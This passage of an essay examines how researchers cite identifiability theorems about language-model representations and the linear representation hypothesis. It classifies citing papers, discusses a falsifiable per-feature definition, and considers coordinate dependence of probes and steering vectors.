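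Requiring codes with few non-zero entries removes most of the remaining freedom. For example, one pair might differ only in colour, by (a, 0), and another only in texture, by (0, b). A code that adds the second entry to the first turns these differences into (a, 0) and (b, b), so the texture difference now has two non-zero entries instead of one. If the pairs are varied enough, the concepts can only be reordered and rescaled. But the argument starts from A, so it can't show that the model represents concepts linearly.

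The confusion arises partly because one name is used for different results. Joshi and colleagues call a method identifiable if it "provably recovers the true underlying factors", up to harmless changes such as reordering. This definition excludes the theorem of Roeder and colleagues. Yet they call their own intermediate result about concepts "linear identifiability", and they prove it by similar algebra. Sébastien Lachapelle co-wrote both this paper and the one by Marconato and colleagues, so the citation looks more like loose wording than a misunderstanding.

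### From "all or none" to "all"

In their sentence, Joshi and colleagues also come closest to reading "all or none" as "all". Marconato and colleagues leave open why linear properties arise, and their theorem gives a reason to expect such properties only if one ignores "none". Still, "could arise" is cautious, and I have found no clear statement that the theorem establishes linear properties in every model.

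One can also legitimately infer "all" from "all or none" by finding a shared property in one model, which rules out "none". But this conclusion relies on the observation as well as the theorem.

*Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theories of large language models, keeps the two questions separate, though its wording might suggest otherwise. It presents the theorem as addressing the "universality" of linear features, and explains in the same sentence that the properties "either hold in all or in none of the distributionally equivalent models". "Universality" can mean that different models have the same features, which fits a theorem about the properties models share. The survey credits a different paper, by Jiang and colleagues, with explaining how linear representations form.

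The word "all" can refer to models or to features. In "all or none", it refers to equivalent models, compared on one property at a time. "All or none" therefore supports neither the strong hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, nor the weak one, that they represent some features this way. Smith drew the distinction between the two hypotheses in 2024, as Lee and colleagues describe.

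### Leaving out the assumptions about data

The third slip is easy to find in short summaries. Gan and colleagues describe Jiang and colleagues as arguing that next-token prediction together with the implicit bias of gradient descent "naturally compels the formation of these linear representations". Lee and colleagues credit Jiang and colleagues with showing that softmax and cross-entropy "promote a linear structure". In these sentences, neither group mentions that the proofs also assume two-valued concepts, tokens that reveal every concept's value, and contexts that either determine a concept's value or leave it open.

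Even in a brief survey, this omission changes the conclusion. A reader could infer that the softmax formula and gradient descent produce parallel differences regardless of the text. That inference is false for a model that exactly fits two word pairs whose log odds are finite but not proportional.

Other papers leave out the assumptions at first but state them later. Zhou and Klindt open by writing that recent theory suggests neural populations "recover the underlying latent variables of the data" up to a linear transformation. They give no conditions there, but then describe their own model of the data in detail. Reizinger and colleagues write in their title that cross-entropy is all one needs, but their abstract adds "under a certain DGP" (data-generating process). It would be unfair to treat a catchy title as a scientific claim when the abstract qualifies it.

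*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) is harder to classify. It says that nonlinear independent component analysis and linear identifiability provide "formal conditions for recovering latents". This is accurate for theorems that assume a source, such as the one by Reizinger and colleagues, but not for the theorem of Roeder and colleagues. Readers can at least tell from the word "conditions" that there are assumptions to check.

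### A small sample of citing papers

There appears to be no systematic audit of how researchers describe these theorems, but a small sample can show the range of descriptions. Full-text searches of the preprint server arXiv in early December 2026 found ten papers from 2025 and 2026 that cite Roeder and colleagues or Marconato and colleagues. The searches were by topic and by the reference entries for those two papers. The ten include a paper by Reizinger and colleagues that was posted in 2024 but published in 2025.

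The table classifies six of the ten papers by whether they discuss models sharing a representation, linear structure emerging, or both without distinguishing them. One of them, *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026), is about when learning produces the same representation each time.

| Paper | How it describes the results | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* | Representations agree up to an unknown linear transformation | Sharing |
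| *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* | Identifiability concerns the transformations that leave a model's predictions unchanged | Sharing |
| Reizinger and colleagues | The theorem of Roeder and colleagues relates "any two learned representations" | Sharing |
| Gan and colleagues | Equivalent models all have a property or all lack it | Sharing |
| Liu and colleagues | Their own identifiability result supports the linear representation hypothesis | Emergence |
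| Joshi and colleagues | Theory justifies why linear properties could arise | Both, without distinction |

Four papers therefore discuss sharing, one discusses emergence, and one confuses the two. Discussing emergence is not itself a mistake. Liu and colleagues base their explanation on a theorem about latent concepts, which at least addresses the right question, whatever problems its proof has.

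The other four papers remain unclassified: one by Rohweder and colleagues, *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction* (2026) and *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025). Depending on how these four describe the theorems, one to five of the ten papers could confuse the two questions. The sample also favours specialists, since people who cite an identifiability theorem are more likely than others to know what it proves.

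Reizinger and colleagues distinguish comparing two models from recovering true latent variables more clearly than anyone else in the sample. But just before doing so, they write, loosely, that Roeder and colleagues prove that different models "converge to learning the same latent representation". The theorem applies to models that already make equal predictions. It doesn't show that training reaches such models, and the representations match only up to a linear map.

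Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) show how to keep existence and uniqueness separate in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, which is outside the sample. They assume that each of a model's vectors is a sum of a few feature directions, with at most K features active at once. They then prove that if the texts combine the features in sufficiently varied ways, no other dictionary of directions can represent the vectors as efficiently. A dictionary with fewer directions would need at least 2K active features for some texts.

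Peng and colleagues state that this theorem "does not prove the existence of atomic features", and add that one might even take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the hypothesis. They therefore test its consequences separately. In two large embedding models, about 70% of the directions found by sparse autoencoders with 4,096 features had close matches in all five larger autoencoders, which had up to 131,072 features. This supports the idea of stable features within a model but doesn't explain why the model has them.

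Venkatesh and Kurapath also separate the two ideas when they write that the linear representation hypothesis "lacks identifiability guarantees". A concept could have a direction in a model even if other directions also fit the evidence.

### A hypothesis that most users assume

Researchers probably misread these theorems less often than they assume linear structure without citing any theorem. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers on Google Scholar that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025. Of these, 447 (73%) were from 2025, 149 were from 2024, and 11 were from 2023.

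They also sorted a selection of papers by how they use the hypothesis. Four support it with theoretical analyses, whereas 38 assume it to justify a method, such as linear probing, steering or sparse autoencoders. Another five assume it to prove something else. The selection contains only about 70 papers, some of them in several categories, so these numbers don't show how common each use is among all 612. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, also observe that the hypothesis is "often invoked informally or implicitly".

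Of the four theoretical analyses, one is by Jiang and colleagues, one is by Liu and colleagues, and two are by Park and colleagues. Lee and colleagues' list correctly omits Roeder and colleagues and Marconato and colleagues, though the omission may not have been deliberate.

A method's results aren't invalid just because researchers assumed the hypothesis. A steering vector that works is useful even if no theorem explains it. But Lee and colleagues object to justifying a method with evidence about a different feature or layer. Theorems about the last layer can't by themselves justify methods for the middle layers. Lee and colleagues also point out that researchers who never try a nonlinear method can't know whether it would have worked better.

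### Stating a claim that evidence could refute

The strong hypothesis is false if even one feature that a network uses has no direction. The weak one is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that the feature in question wasn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose a definition that applies to one feature at a time. A researcher must specify the model, the layer, the feature, the distribution of texts, a measure of error and the largest acceptable error ε. Write e(x) for the vector at the chosen layer and y(x) for the feature's true value. The layer represents the feature linearly if there are a matrix W and a vector b such that

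the average error of W e(x) + b as an estimate of y(x) is at most ε.

If the error is the share of wrong answers and ε is 0.05, the definition requires a linear probe with 95% accuracy. Specifying the texts matters because a probe can succeed on familiar combinations of features and fail on new ones, a risk that *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* also raises. Researchers can still redefine a feature after a probe fails, as in the Othello example, but they then have to state a new claim.

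Lee and colleagues call this part of the definition "representation formation". The term means only that a linear probe can read the feature, and does not describe how the feature became readable. They distinguish it from "representation use", which a probe cannot establish. A model uses the representation if a specified change to e(x) produces the corresponding change in the output. For instance, adding a gender direction should turn "king" into "queen".

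With such a definition, the questions of identifiability and emergence are easier to separate. In the last layer, probes carry over between distribution-equivalent models that satisfy the diversity condition and have vectors of equal length, so either all of these models represent the feature linearly within the tolerance or none does. This identifiability result does not explain why the models represent some features linearly and not others, a question of emergence that Lee and colleagues list as open.

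*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* adds that researchers must specify a group, meaning the set of changes to the vectors that don't count as real differences. The affine group contains every invertible linear map, with or without a shift, and keeps parallel differences parallel. The similarity group allows only rotations, reflections, uniform scaling and shifts, so it also preserves angles. The isometry group excludes scaling, so it preserves lengths too.

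Whether a steering vector and a probe's weights point in the same direction depends on the coordinates, because a change of coordinates affects them differently. Suppose the steering vector v and the weights w are both (1, 0). Multiplying every representation by the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) leaves v at (1, 0), but w must become (1, −1) for the probe to give the same outputs. The two vectors are then 45 degrees apart, although the probe's outputs and the steering vector's effect have not changed.

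The paper finds a similar shift in a well-known study by Arditi and colleagues, who computed a single vector for a model's refusal to answer. The vector's length affected the result when they added it to the model's representations, but not when they removed its direction from them. Both interventions worked, but the first concerns a vector and the second only a direction, so evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other.

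In standard dot-product attention, each score is the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by the inverse of its transpose preserves every score, just as a similar change to embeddings and unembeddings preserves every prediction. The architecture therefore allows the angle between two queries to change without changing what the model computes.

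For the same reason, even someone who avoids the three slips would be wrong to cite linear identifiability to explain why two models have similar cosines between concepts. But the paper's hierarchy of groups stops at affine maps, so it doesn't cover nonlinear distortions like the cosine wave in the three-token model of Marconato and colleagues.
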